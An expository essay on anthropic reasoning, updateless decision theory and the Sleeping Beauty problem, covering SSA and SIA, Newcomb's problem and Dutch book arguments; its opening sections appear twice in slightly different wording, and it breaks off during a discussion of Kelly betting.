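# Anthropic reasoning and updateless decision theory: what is still disputed, and what can be built on it

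## The two disputes and the ideas they use

Anthropic reasoning is the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist, and exist at a particular place and time. Cosmologists use it to test theories of a universe too large to observe in full, and philosophers study it through puzzles about people who lose their memories or have exact copies. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai published in 2009. An agent who follows it acts on the plan that looked best before any evidence arrived, even if the evidence now favours a different action.

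The foundations of both anthropic reasoning and decision theory are still disputed. The two main rules for anthropic belief give different probabilities even in a case as simple as a coin toss. Decision theorists have argued for more than fifty years over Newcomb's problem, a choice between taking one box or two, and UDT is one of the later theories proposed in that debate.

### Credence, updating and the fishing net

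A person's credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. Her prior is her credence before she gets a piece of evidence. Updating means changing her credences by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a large pond holds either only long fish (over six inches) or equal numbers of long and short fish, and an angler gives each hypothesis a prior of 1/2. She draws one fish at random and it is long. The probability of this was 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second. Multiplying each by its prior gives 1/2 and 1/4, so her credence that all the fish are long rises to 2/3. After three long fish in a row, it is 8/9.

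Now suppose her net has a mesh so wide that short fish slip through. The probability that a fish she lands is long is then 1 under both hypotheses, so her credence stays at 1/2 even after a hundred fish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) opens *Anthropic Bias* with the example of such a net, which he takes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. The net creates a selection effect, meaning that the way the data were collected has filtered them, and an inference that ignores this filter goes wrong.

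Some filters come from the observer rather than the instrument. People could only have found themselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved. Bostrom argues that this observation is equally likely whether such life is common or rare, provided it arises somewhere in either case, so it is not evidence that intelligent life evolves on most planets like Earth. Asking other civilisations would not help, since they would all report that it had evolved on their planets too. Bostrom calls such filters observation selection effects, and anthropic reasoning began as the attempt to correct for them.

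### Self-locating belief and the two rules

A person can know everything about what the world contains and still not know where in it she is. Bostrom imagines a world consisting of a dungeon with a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red, with one prisoner in each. The prisoners know all this but cannot see the colour of their own cells. A prisoner's belief about her own cell is a self-locating belief, meaning that it concerns who, where or when she is rather than what the world is like. Most people find it intuitive that she should give blue a credence of 0.9. An argument for that number is that if the prisoners all share any other credence, a bookmaker can offer them bets on which they are sure to lose money as a group.

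The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) generalises the answer. Under SSA, a person should reason as if she were a random draw from all the actual observers in her reference class, the set of observers among whom she counts herself a random member. SSA is a rule for assigning credences, so it applies even if no draw took place, for example if the prisoners have always been in their cells.

The rule also has a use in cosmology. If the universe is large and random enough, every possible observation occurs somewhere in it, even if only in a brain formed by chance collisions in a gas cloud. The background radiation left over from the early universe measures about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a vast universe where the true figure was 3.1, someone would still read 2.7, so the bare fact that somebody has read 2.7 favours neither figure. Bostrom uses SSA to make the reading count as evidence.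 Most observers read their instruments correctly, so a random observer who reads 2.7 is probably in a universe where 2.7 is right. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that the problem arises even without brains formed by chance, because ordinary experiments sometimes mislead, and in a large enough universe somebody has had a misleading result about anything.

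So far, the number of observers has been the same on every hypothesis. The dispute begins when the number differs between hypotheses. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and ten people if it lands tails, each alone in an identical closed room. You are in one of these rooms and know how the machine works. What is your credence in tails?

If the reference class is the people the machine creates, all of its members are in your situation, whether there is one (heads) or ten (tails). A random member was certain to have your evidence either way, so under SSA your credence in tails stays at 1/2. The rival rule, the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), weights each hypothesis by the number of observers in your situation it contains. Tails gets a weight of 1/2 × 10 and heads 1/2 × 1, so your credence in tails rises to 10/11.

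If a hypothesis being true would mean that there are *n* observers with exactly your evidence and *r* observers in your reference class, you multiply its prior by *n*/*r* under SSA and by *n* under SIA. Under either rule, you then rescale so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses sum to 1.

Suppose next that the rooms have numbers, that the only person on heads gets room 1, and that you find a 1 on your door. Under SSA the fraction *n*/*r* is now 1 on heads and 1/10 on tails, so your credence in tails drops from 1/2 to 1/11. Under SIA there is one person with your evidence on either hypothesis, so your credence in tails drops from 10/11 to 1/2. Bostrom uses a two-room version, with beards in place of door numbers, to show that some drop is compulsory. Any other number on the door would have proved tails, so finding a 1 has to lower your credence in tails. Both rules lower it, but from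 different starting points, so SIA leaves you at even odds while SSA leaves you strongly inclined to the smaller population. If you replace the door number with a person's place in the order of human births, the same calculation gives the Doomsday argument for early extinction, which is the best-known objection to SSA. The corresponding objection to SIA is that it makes you nearly certain of any theory that multiplies observers enough.

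Another difficulty with SSA is that someone has to choose the reference class, and the choice affects the answer. Suppose ten engineers are outside the rooms and exist however the coin lands. If the reference class includes them, 1 observer in 11 is in a closed room on heads, and 10 in 20 are on tails. The SSA credence in tails, before anyone reads a door, then becomes 11/13 instead of 1/2, even though the coin and the rooms are the same. With a million engineers, it comes very close to 10/11, the SIA figure.

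The reference class has to include more than the observers with exactly your evidence, but it is not obvious how many more. If it included only them, *n*/*r* would equal 1 on every hypothesis that contains anyone like you, and the rule could not favour one of those hypotheses over another. Seeing a 1 on your door would leave you at 1/2, although a 7 would have proved tails, and a thermometer reading of 2.7 degrees would again favour nothing. Neal reports Bostrom's defence that choosing a reference class is like choosing a prior, and rejects it. Neal argues that a prior reflects beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class reflects an ethical judgement if it reflects anything, and ethics should not change anyone's belief about a coin. I find no answer to that objection in the analogy itself, since two people can agree on every fact about the rooms and the engineers and still get 1/2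 and 11/13 by choosing different reference classes.

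## The two disputes and the ideas they use

Anthropic reasoning is the study of what people may infer from the fact that they exist, and that they exist at a particular place and time. Cosmologists use it to test theories of a universe too large to observe in full, and philosophers study it through puzzles about people who lose their memories or have exact copies. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai published in 2009. An agent who follows it acts on the plan that looked best before any evidence arrived, even when the evidence now favours a different action.

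The foundations of both subjects are in dispute. The two main rules for anthropic belief give different probabilities even in a case as simple as a coin toss. Decision theorists have argued for more than fifty years over Newcomb's problem, a choice between taking one box or two, and UDT is one of the newer theories in that argument.

### Credence, updating and the fishing net

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. Her prior is her credence before she gets a piece of evidence. Updating means changing her credences by Bayes' rule. She multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

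Suppose a large pond contains either only long fish (over six inches) or equal numbers of long and short fish, and an angler gives each hypothesis a prior of 1/2. She draws one fish at random, and it is long. The probability of drawing a long fish is 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second. Multiplying these by the priors gives 1/2 and 1/4, so her credence that all the fish are long rises to 2/3. After three long fish in a row, it is 8/9.

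If her net has a mesh so wide that short fish slip through, every fish she catches will be long whichever hypothesis is true. Both probabilities are then 1, so her credence stays at 1/2 even after a hundred fish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Anthropic Bias* (2002) with this example, which he takes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. It illustrates a selection effect, in which the way data are collected filters them, and an inference that ignores the filter goes wrong.

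Evidence can be filtered by the need for an observer as well as by the limits of an instrument. For example, people could only have found themselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved. Bostrom argues that we are therefore equally likely to observe that it evolved on Earth whether such life is common or rare, provided it arises somewhere, so this observation is not evidence that it evolves on most planets like Earth. Asking other civilisations would not help, since they would all report that life had evolved on their planets too. Bostrom calls this kind of filter an observation selection effect, and anthropic reasoning is the attempt to correct for such effects.

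### Self-locating belief and the two rules

A person can know everything about what the world contains and still not know where in it she is. Bostrom imagines a world consisting of a dungeon with a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red, with one prisoner in each. The prisoners know all this but cannot see the colour of their own cells. A prisoner's belief about her own cell is a self-locating belief, which concerns who, where or when she is rather than what the world is like. Most people say she should give blue a credence of 0.9. A betting argument supports this intuition. If the prisoners all share any other credence, a bookmaker can offer them bets on which they are sure to lose money as a group.

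The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) generalises this answer. Under SSA, a person should reason as if she were drawn at random from all the actual observers in some set, called her reference class. SSA is a rule for assigning credences and doesn't require that any draw took place, so it applies even if the prisoners have always been in their cells.

Bostrom also uses SSA to explain how observations can be evidence in a very large universe. If the universe is large and random enough, every possible observation occurs somewhere in it, even if only in a brain formed by chance collisions in a gas cloud. The background radiation that fills space is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a vast universe where the true figure was 3.1, someone would still read 2.7, so the fact that somebody has read 2.7 favours neither figure. With SSA, the reading is evidence again, because most observers read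 their instruments correctly, and a random observer who reads 2.7 is therefore probably in a universe where 2.7 is right. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that the problem arises even without brains formed by chance, because ordinary experiments sometimes mislead, and in a large enough universe somebody has probably had a misleading result about any quantity of interest.

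In the cases so far, the number of observers has been the same on every hypothesis. The dispute begins with cases where the number varies. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and ten if it lands tails, each alone in an identical closed room. You are in one of these rooms and know how the machine works. What is your credence in tails?

The machine creates one person on heads and ten on tails, all of them in your situation. If these people are the reference class, a random member was certain to have your evidence either way, so under SSA your credence in tails stays at 1/2. The rival rule, the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), weights each hypothesis's prior probability by the number of observers in your situation it contains. Tails gets a weight of 1/2 × 10 and heads 1/2 × 1, so your credence in tails rises to 10/11.

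Suppose a hypothesis implies that *n* observers have exactly your evidence and *r* observers are in your reference class. You multiply its prior by *n*/*r* under SSA, or by *n* under SIA. You then rescale the results across all hypotheses so that they sum to 1.

Suppose next that the rooms are numbered, that the only person on heads gets room 1, and that you find a 1 on your door. Under SSA, the fraction *n*/*r* is now 1 on heads and 1/10 on tails, so your credence in tails drops from 1/2 to 1/11. Under SIA, there is one person with your evidence on either hypothesis, so your credence in tails drops from 10/11 to 1/2. Bostrom uses a two-room version, with beards in place of door numbers, to show that your credence in tails must drop. Any number other than 1 would have proved tails, so finding a 1 has to lower your credence in it.

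Both rules are consistent with that. They differ in their starting probabilities, and so in whether a person who knows her number should give the two populations even odds or strongly favor the smaller one. If the door number is replaced with a person's place in the order of human births, the same calculation becomes the Doomsday argument for early extinction, which is the best-known objection to SSA. The corresponding objection to SIA is that it gives near-certainty to any theory that implies enough additional observers.

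Another difficulty for SSA is that someone has to choose the reference class. Suppose there are also ten engineers outside the rooms, who exist however the coin lands. If the reference class includes them, 1 observer in 11 is in a closed room on heads, and 10 in 20 are on tails. The SSA credence in tails before anyone reads a door is then 11/13 instead of 1/2, although the coin and the rooms are the same. With a million engineers, it is very close to 10/11, the SIA figure.

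The reference class has to include more than the observers with exactly your evidence. Otherwise *n*/*r* would equal 1 on every hypothesis that contains anyone like you, and your evidence could not favour one such hypothesis over another. The 1 on your door would leave you at 1/2, although a 7 would have proved tails, and a reading of 2.7 degrees would again favour nothing. It is not obvious how much wider the class should be. Bostrom compares the choice to the choice of a prior, about which reasonable people may differ. Neal rejects the comparison because a prior reflects beliefs about the world, whereas he thinks a reference class reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything, and ethics should not change anyone's belief about a fact. The engineers example supports Neal to some extent, since two people can agree on everything about the set-up and still arrive at 1/2 and 11/13.

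SIA doesn't require choosing a reference class. Bostrom originally stated it as an extra assumption added to SSA, that one's own existence favours hypotheses with many observers. Neal shows that the reference class then cancels, provided it includes everyone who could have had your evidence. The extra assumption multiplies the prior by *r* and SSA multiplies it by *n*/*r*, which leaves a factor of *n*. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, uses the name SIA for the combined rule, as most people in the field now do. The combined rule gives 10/11 here.

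### Newcomb's problem

The dispute about choice has its own standard puzzle, devised by the physicist William Newcomb. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the closed box only if it forecast that you would take that box alone.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act that causes the best expected results. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the predictor has already acted and nothing you do now can change what is in the closed box. Whatever it holds, taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 richer than taking only the closed one.

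Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news about the results. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, learning that you will take only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Learning that you will take both boxes is worth $1,000 plus a 1 in 100 chance of the million, or $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes only the closed box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

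People who take one box tend to leave rich, and the two sides draw different lessons from that. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz defends the causal view with a variant in which the boxes are transparent. Taking both guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, and he calls it the rational choice, though he grants that almost all who take one box get a million dollars and most who take both get $1,000. On this view, the predictor has rewarded a disposition, and the wealth of the people who have it does not make their act sensible. His opponents hold that a way of choosing that reliably leaves people poorer is not worth calling rational. The two sides disagree about whether to evaluate the single act, with the contents of the box held constant, or the way of choosing that the predictor was responding to.

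### Policies, and what UDT proposes

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability of each action, to every observation the agent might make. Someone who may see either of two signals and can answer each in two ways has four policies to pick from, leaving randomising aside. The *ex ante* optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value by the credences the agent had before any of the evidence arrived. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected value of a policy *f* as

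EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over the possible courses of events *E*, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent follows *f*, and *U*(*E*) is how much the agent values it.

UDT is the proposal that an agent should find the *ex ante* optimal policy and take the action that policy assigns to its observation. The agent never uses the observation to revise the credences it used to rank the policies.

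An agent that follows updateless decision theory still takes evidence into account in most cases. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one after another, and before each draw the agent states a probability of red and is scored for accuracy. The plan with the best average score is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. Updating would give the same numbers. The agent's answer after a red ball does not affect its score in the cases where the ball was white, so the best plan for the whole game consists of the best answer to each situation taken separately.

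The match can fail when what the agent would do on one observation affects what happens on another. A predictor or a copy of the agent can create such a link. The best overall policy may then require the agent to take a loss in exchange for gains in situations that its evidence has ruled out, and an agent that has updated on that evidence counts only the loss.

The case for taking it rests on consistency over time. An agent whose preferences shift predictably as evidence comes in will want to bind its later self in advance. Armstrong notes that outsiders may exploit an agent that fails to do so, by making a trade with it now and reversing the trade later at a profit. The natural objection is that it is too late to make such a commitment once the evidence is in. Most of the argument about UDT is over whether an agent can be bound by a commitment that would have been worth making but that it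 never made.

### Why the disputes belong together

Anthropic reasoning is about how the evidence of one's own situation should change belief, while defenders of UDT deny that such evidence should change the plan. The two questions are closely tied, as the coin that creates one person or ten illustrates. Suppose the ten are exact copies of the one, each person wants everyone in the rooms to have as much money as possible in total, and each can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. How much should a person pay for it?

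A causal decision theorist who accepts SIA counts only the ticket she buys, because her purchase has no effect in the other rooms. Her credence in tails is 10/11, so she pays up to 10/11 of a dollar, about 91 cents. An evidential decision theorist who accepts SSA has a credence of only 1/2, but she takes her own purchase as proof that every copy buys too. At a price of *x* dollars, she expects a gain of 1/2 × 10(1 − *x*) from tails and a loss of 1/2 × *x* from heads, so buying is worthwhile if *x* is below 10/11. Both therefore have the same price limit despite their different credences. Armstrong's general point is that we cannot infer either a person's anthropic rule or her decision theory from her acts alone.

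An updateless agent gets the same price without settling on a credence. Before the toss, the policy of buying at *x* has the value just computed, and that calculation uses only the probability of a fair coin. The price also depends on the agent's values. If the people in the rooms cared about the average gain per person instead of the total, the ten tickets together would count no more than the one, and the best policy would be to pay at most 50 cents.

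Wei Dai came to UDT through anthropic reasoning. His *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes Newcomb's problem, Sleeping Beauty (a puzzle about a coin toss and memory loss), and uncertainty about one's own location. In a comment there, he traces his interest to a post he wrote in 1997, when he had no interest in AI and was asking how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied. For a while he had his own anthropic theory, UDASSA. The *UDASSA* page on Issa Rice's wiki quotes him as calling it his main approach to anthropic reasoning until he "gave it up in favor of UDT".

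The nine cases start with the credence of a single sleeper, then move to choices and to large claims about the universe that rest on self-location. The last cases involve predictors and games between agents who each want to plan first.

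## Sleeping Beauty and the credence on waking

On Sunday, researchers put a volunteer called Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep until the experiment is over. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget the waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the whole plan in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. What should her credence then be that the coin landed heads?

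Elga argued for 1/3 in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), and David Lewis defended 1/2 a year later. Philosophers have since divided into thirders and halfers. The labels refer to two ways of reasoning, which can give other fractions if the coin is biased or the number of wakings changes.

Sleeping Beauty has the same structure as the case where a coin toss creates one person or ten, except that the coin determines how many times Beauty wakes, once on heads and twice on tails. SSA gives heads a credence of 1/2 if the reference class is Beauty's wakings, and SIA gives it 1/3. Elga argues for 1/3 and Lewis for 1/2 without assuming either rule.

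### Elga's argument for 1/3

When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities: it is Monday and the coin landed heads (H1), Monday and tails (T1), or Tuesday and tails (T2). The coin landed heads only in H1, so her credence in heads equals her credence in H1.

If she learned that the coin landed tails, she would know that she was in T1 or T2. These feel exactly alike and differ only in what day it is, so Elga says she should give them equal credence. Learning that the coin landed tails would rule out H1 without changing the ratio of her credences in T1 and T2, so those credences must have been equal already.

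Elga then compares H1 with T1. The researchers wake Beauty on Monday however the coin lands, so they could put off the toss until Monday night, and Elga holds that the delay should not change her credence on waking. Suppose they do wait, and she learns that it is Monday. Her credence that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads should be 1/2, so she should now give H1 and T1 equal credence. Learning the day ruled out only T2, so she should have given them equal credence before she learned it too. All three possibilities therefore get 1/3.

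The argument doesn't rest on Beauty's inability to tell the three possibilities apart. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (Walleghem, 2024) applies the same steps to a coin that lands heads one time in four. H1 is then a third as likely as T1, while T1 and T2 are still equally likely, so her credence in heads is 1/7.

Elga points out that on his answer, Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has learned nothing that rules out any way the world might be and could have predicted the fall. Under Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, someone who is certain what her credence will be tomorrow, with no new information and no mental lapse in between, should already have that credence today. Elga takes Beauty to be a counterexample. On waking, she no longer knows what day it is, and the day is evidence about how the coin landed. Her credence in heads would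 be 1/2 if she knew it was Monday and 0 if she knew it was Tuesday. Weighting these by 2/3 and 1/3, her credences that it is Monday and that it is Tuesday, gives 1/3. The more wakings tails brings, the further her credence in heads falls. With a million, she would wake nearly certain of tails, and she would have known on Sunday that this would happen.

### Lewis's argument for 1/2

On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2. Lewis argues that waking gives her no evidence about the coin, because she already knew she would wake at least once, so her credence should stay at 1/2. He agrees with Elga that T1 and T2 are equally likely, so each gets 1/4.

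If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out T2. Her credence in heads rises to 2/3, which is the 1/2 she gave to H1 divided by the 3/4 she gave to Monday. On Elga's view, the same news raises her credence in heads from 1/3 to 1/2. Lewis accepts the 2/3, but it is hard to defend if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, because Beauty would then have a credence of 2/3 that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads.

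Some thirders attack Lewis's premise that waking gives no evidence. Walleghem imagines a Prince Probability who visits the laboratory without knowing the day. If each waking lasts an hour, Beauty is awake for 1 hour in 48 if the coin lands heads and 2 in 48 if it lands tails. So if the prince finds her awake, his credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Beauty learns nothing about the coin from his visit, so Walleghem concludes that her credence in heads should have been 1/3 all along.

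A halfer can reply that Beauty and the prince have different evidence. The prince might have found her asleep, but Beauty could never have observed herself asleep, so only her observation has passed through a filter like the angler's net. Walleghem's calculation treats the present moment as a random one from the whole 48 hours for both of them, and a halfer has no reason to accept that for Beauty.

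Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius offered a variant that avoids this reply. The researchers wake Beauty on Tuesday after heads too, but a few minutes later they tell her that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. When she first wakes, there are four possibilities, and she gives each 1/4. If the minutes pass and nobody speaks, she rules out heads and Tuesday, and the other three remain equally likely. Even under SSA, her credence in heads is now 1/3, because silence was certain if the coin landed tails but had only a 1/2 chance if it landed heads. A halfer who still answers 1/2 in the original case has to explain why being awake for a few minutes on a day that Beauty knows is not today should make this difference. SSA faced the same problem in the case of the engineers outside the rooms.

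### Double-halfers

Double-halfers say that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and should stay 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. This is consistent with both Lewis's view that she has learned nothing on waking and Elga's view that her credence in heads should be 1/2 when a fair coin has not yet been tossed.

Ordinary updating can't keep heads at 1/2 both when Beauty wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. If H1 has 1/2 and learning that it is Monday leaves H1 and T1 equal, then T1 must also have had 1/2, which leaves nothing for T2. Double-halfers therefore need either another rule for changing credences or another account of what Beauty learns. Mikaël Cozic proposes a rule called imaging, in which the credence of a possibility that she rules out goes to the closest remaining possibility. When Beauty rules out T2, its 1/4 goes entirely to T1, which belongs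 to the same history of the world, and heads stays at 1/2. Bostrom instead gives another account of what Beauty learns. In a 2007 paper, he claims that his "hybrid model" is consistent with Bayesian updating once we look closely at what conditioning on indexical (self-locating) information involves.

Michael Titelbaum argued in 2012 that even these rules don't always assign 1/2 to a fair coin landing heads. Suppose the researchers toss one coin on Monday night to decide whether to wake Beauty on Tuesday, and another on Tuesday night that decides nothing. When Beauty wakes, she considers whether today's coin will land heads. A double-halfer gives 1/2 to H1 (heads, Monday), where it will, and 1/4 to T2 (tails, Tuesday), where it has a 1/2 chance. Her credence in heads is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, even though the coin is fair and hasn't been tossed yet. A thirder gives 1/3 to each of H1 and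 T2, so her credence is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

### A recent defence of the halfer

*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang 2026) defends Lewis's version of halfing. Zhang, a physicist, is partly motivated by the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which on Zhang's reading gives 1/2 for a quantum coin. The paper also tries to refute the main arguments for 1/3 in the ordinary case.

Zhang argues against Elga using a point from Marc Burock. If the toss is on Monday night, learning that it is Monday also tells Beauty that nobody has tossed the coin yet, which she wouldn't learn if the toss were on Sunday. Zhang therefore moves the toss back to Sunday night, lets it decide only whether Beauty wakes on Tuesday, and calculates a credence of 2/3 in heads given that it is Monday.

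The calculation assumes the halfer's answer, because it starts from a credence of 1/2 in H1, the only possibility with heads in it. Burock's point also proves too much. Zhang accepts that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 on learning that it is Monday, if the toss is still to come. Zhang also accepts ordinary updating and the equality of T1 and T2. Together these imply that her credence should be 1/3 on waking under the Monday timetable. Zhang's position thus makes Beauty's credence on waking depend on when the coin is tossed, even though she cannot see it.

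Zhang also compares thirders with d'Alembert, who thought the chance of at least one head in two tosses was 2/3 because he counted three outcomes and treated them as equally likely. The comparison fails because Elga doesn't get his equalities by counting outcomes, as the 1/7 for the biased coin shows.

Zhang also disputes Titelbaum's argument from a variant called Technicolor Beauty. A friend rolls a die to decide whether to show Beauty red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If the coin lands heads, she sees only Monday's paper. There are four equally likely combinations of coin and die. When she sees red, she rules out the one in which the coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. The coin landed heads in one of the other three, so her credence in heads is 1/3. The same reasoning gives 1/3 if she sees blue, so Titelbaum concludes that her credence should already have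 been 1/3 before she looked.

Zhang replies that Beauty sees both colours if the coin lands tails, so "red" and "blue" overlap and she can't average her credences over them. The colours she sees over the whole experiment can overlap in this way, but the sheet she is looking at now is only one colour. Zhang agrees that her credence in heads is 1/3 after she sees either colour. So on Zhang's view, Beauty wakes with a credence of 1/2 and knows it will fall to 1/3 when she looks at the sheet, even though its colour is irrelevant to how the coin landed.

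*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) works out a better reply for halfers. Beauty can treat her waking as a random draw from the wakings she actually has. If the coin lands heads and Monday's colour is red, a random waking is certain to be red. If it lands tails, a random waking is red only half the time, whichever colour comes first. The weights are then 1/4 for heads and 1/8 for each of the two colour orders on tails, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. This reply applies SSA to wakings, so it again depends on a reference class.

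Neal reaches 1/3 without Titelbaum's coloured paper, relying instead on the small details that make any two wakings differ. His rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), is to condition on the fact that someone with exactly your memories and sensations exists, and on nothing about which person or waking is yours. Neal treats this as the ordinary principle that one should use all of one's evidence. If the chance that a given waking has precisely the details Beauty notices is tiny, then the chance that at least one waking has them is about twice as large on tails, when she wakes twice, as on heads.

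### Counting wakings and counting experiments

The quickest argument for 1/3 is about frequency. If the researchers run the experiment a hundred times and get fifty heads, Beauty wakes 150 times, and fifty of those wakings, or a third, follow heads. If she guessed "heads" every time she woke, she would be right at a third of her wakings but in half of the experiments.

Measures of accuracy split in the same way. Suppose Beauty reports a credence *p* in heads at every waking and pays a penalty equal to the square of her error, which is (1 − *p*)² on heads and *p*² on tails. If we add up the penalties in each experiment, her expected total is

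½(1 − *p*)² + ½ · 2*p*²,

which is smallest at *p* = 1/3. If we average the penalties within each experiment, the 2 disappears and the best report is 1/2. Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton found this pattern when they compared total with average inaccuracy. Someone who already cares about one of these totals can read off the best report, but the arithmetic gives her no reason to care about one over the other. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory asks for the agent's values in such cases and never gives Beauty a credence at all.

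Zhang argues that the frequency argument confuses weight with probability. If a game pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails, a third of the long-run winnings come from heads, but that doesn't mean the coin lands heads a third of the time. Berry Groisman had used a similar example to distinguish two questions. An experimenter puts one green ball in a box after heads and two red balls after tails. The chance that he puts in a green ball on a given toss is 1/2, and the chance of later drawing a green ball from the full box is 1/3. Groisman thinks Beauty's question is like the one about drawing, and Zhang thinks it is like the one about putting in a ball. Zhang is right that frequencies alone don't prove 1/3, but they don't support 1/2 either, because the dispute is over whether Beauty, at one waking among several, is in the position of the person drawing a ball.

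### Betting against Beauty

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept one by one, but that together lose her money whatever happens. If only one of the two credences exposed Beauty to a Dutch book, that would be a reason to reject that credence. Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers Beauty an even bet on tails for 15. At every waking, he offers her an even bet on heads for 10. If she accepts them all, she loses 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

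| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 | +15 |
| Monday's bet | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer considers each of these bets fair, and a small bonus on each would make her want to take it. The bookmaker needs no information that Beauty lacks, so he could go to sleep and take the drug alongside her and still carry out his plan.

Without that condition, as Hitchcock showed, thirders look vulnerable to a sure loss. On Sunday the bookmaker sells Beauty a bet on heads that costs 15 and pays 30, and on Monday a bet on tails that costs 20 and pays 30. A thirder considers each bet fair when it is offered, but together they lose her 5 however the coin lands. The plan works only if someone makes sure that the second bet is offered on Monday and not on Tuesday. If Beauty knew the plan, she would infer from the offer that it was Monday, return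 to a credence of 1/2 in tails and refuse the bet.

Hitchcock's Dutch book works only against halfers who use causal decision theory. Such a halfer treats the bet in front of her as the only one her choice affects, and values it at ½ × 10 − ½ × 10, or zero before the bonus. Kai Draper and Joel Pust, building on Arntzenius, pointed out that a halfer who uses evidential decision theory treats her choice as evidence of what she does on the other day, because she reasons from the same information on both days. If the coin landed tails, accepting now means accepting twice and losing 20. She values the bet at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20, or −5, so she refuses it.

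Draper and Pust also built a Dutch book that works against Lewisian halfers whichever decision theory they use. The bookmaker tells Beauty that it is Monday before he offers the second bet, so she has only one such bet to consider. For example, on Sunday she bets 15 on tails at even odds. Once she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads is 2/3, so she accepts a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails. She again loses 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The book doesn't work against double-halfers, because their credence in heads is still 1/2 on Monday.

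Rachael Briggs gave a general result in 2010. If Beauty always wakes with the same information, two combinations are safe from Dutch books, namely thirding with CDT and halfing with EDT. Write *C*(*W*) for the Sunday credence in a course of events *W*, *N*(*W*) for the number of wakings in it, and *X*(*W*) for what one bet pays there. Both kinds of Beauty accept the bet when

Σ *C*(*W*) · *N*(*W*) · *X*(*W*) > 0.

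The thirder has *N* in the formula because her credence is proportional to the number of wakings, and the evidential halfer has it because she expects to win or lose the bet *N* times. A thirder who uses EDT counts the wakings twice, once in her credence and once in her payoffs, and Briggs constructed a Dutch book against her too. On Sunday she bets 15 on heads at even odds, and at each waking she is offered a bet that loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. She expects to win the waking bet twice if the coin landed tails, so she values it at 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0, and even a tiny bonus makes her accept it. She then loses about 5 overall, whether the coin landed heads or tails.

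Zhang uses Briggs's result to argue for 1/2, claiming that CDT is the wrong theory for this problem. One of Zhang's reasons is that CDT suits choices whose outcome depends on facts already fixed, whereas on Monday Beauty hasn't yet made her Tuesday choice. But CDT also applies when the outcome depends on future facts, because it ranks acts only by what they will cause, and the drug prevents Monday's choice from affecting Tuesday's. Zhang adds that Beauty could refuse to take part once she heard about the bets. But the victim of any Dutch book could do the same, and refusing wouldn't make Beauty's credences more coherent.

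The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* (2008) defends halfers in a different way, arguing that losing to a Dutch book doesn't show that a halfer is irrational. Causal decision theorists already defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem in a similar way.

### Bets in proportion to wealth

All of these arguments assume that Beauty should accept any bet with a positive expected value. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz 2025) rejects that assumption for bets made in sequence. A gamble that adds 50 per cent to your wealth on heads and takes away 40 per cent on tails has an expected gain of 5 per cent. But one head and one tail together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so someone who keeps staking everything on it will almost certainly be ruined.

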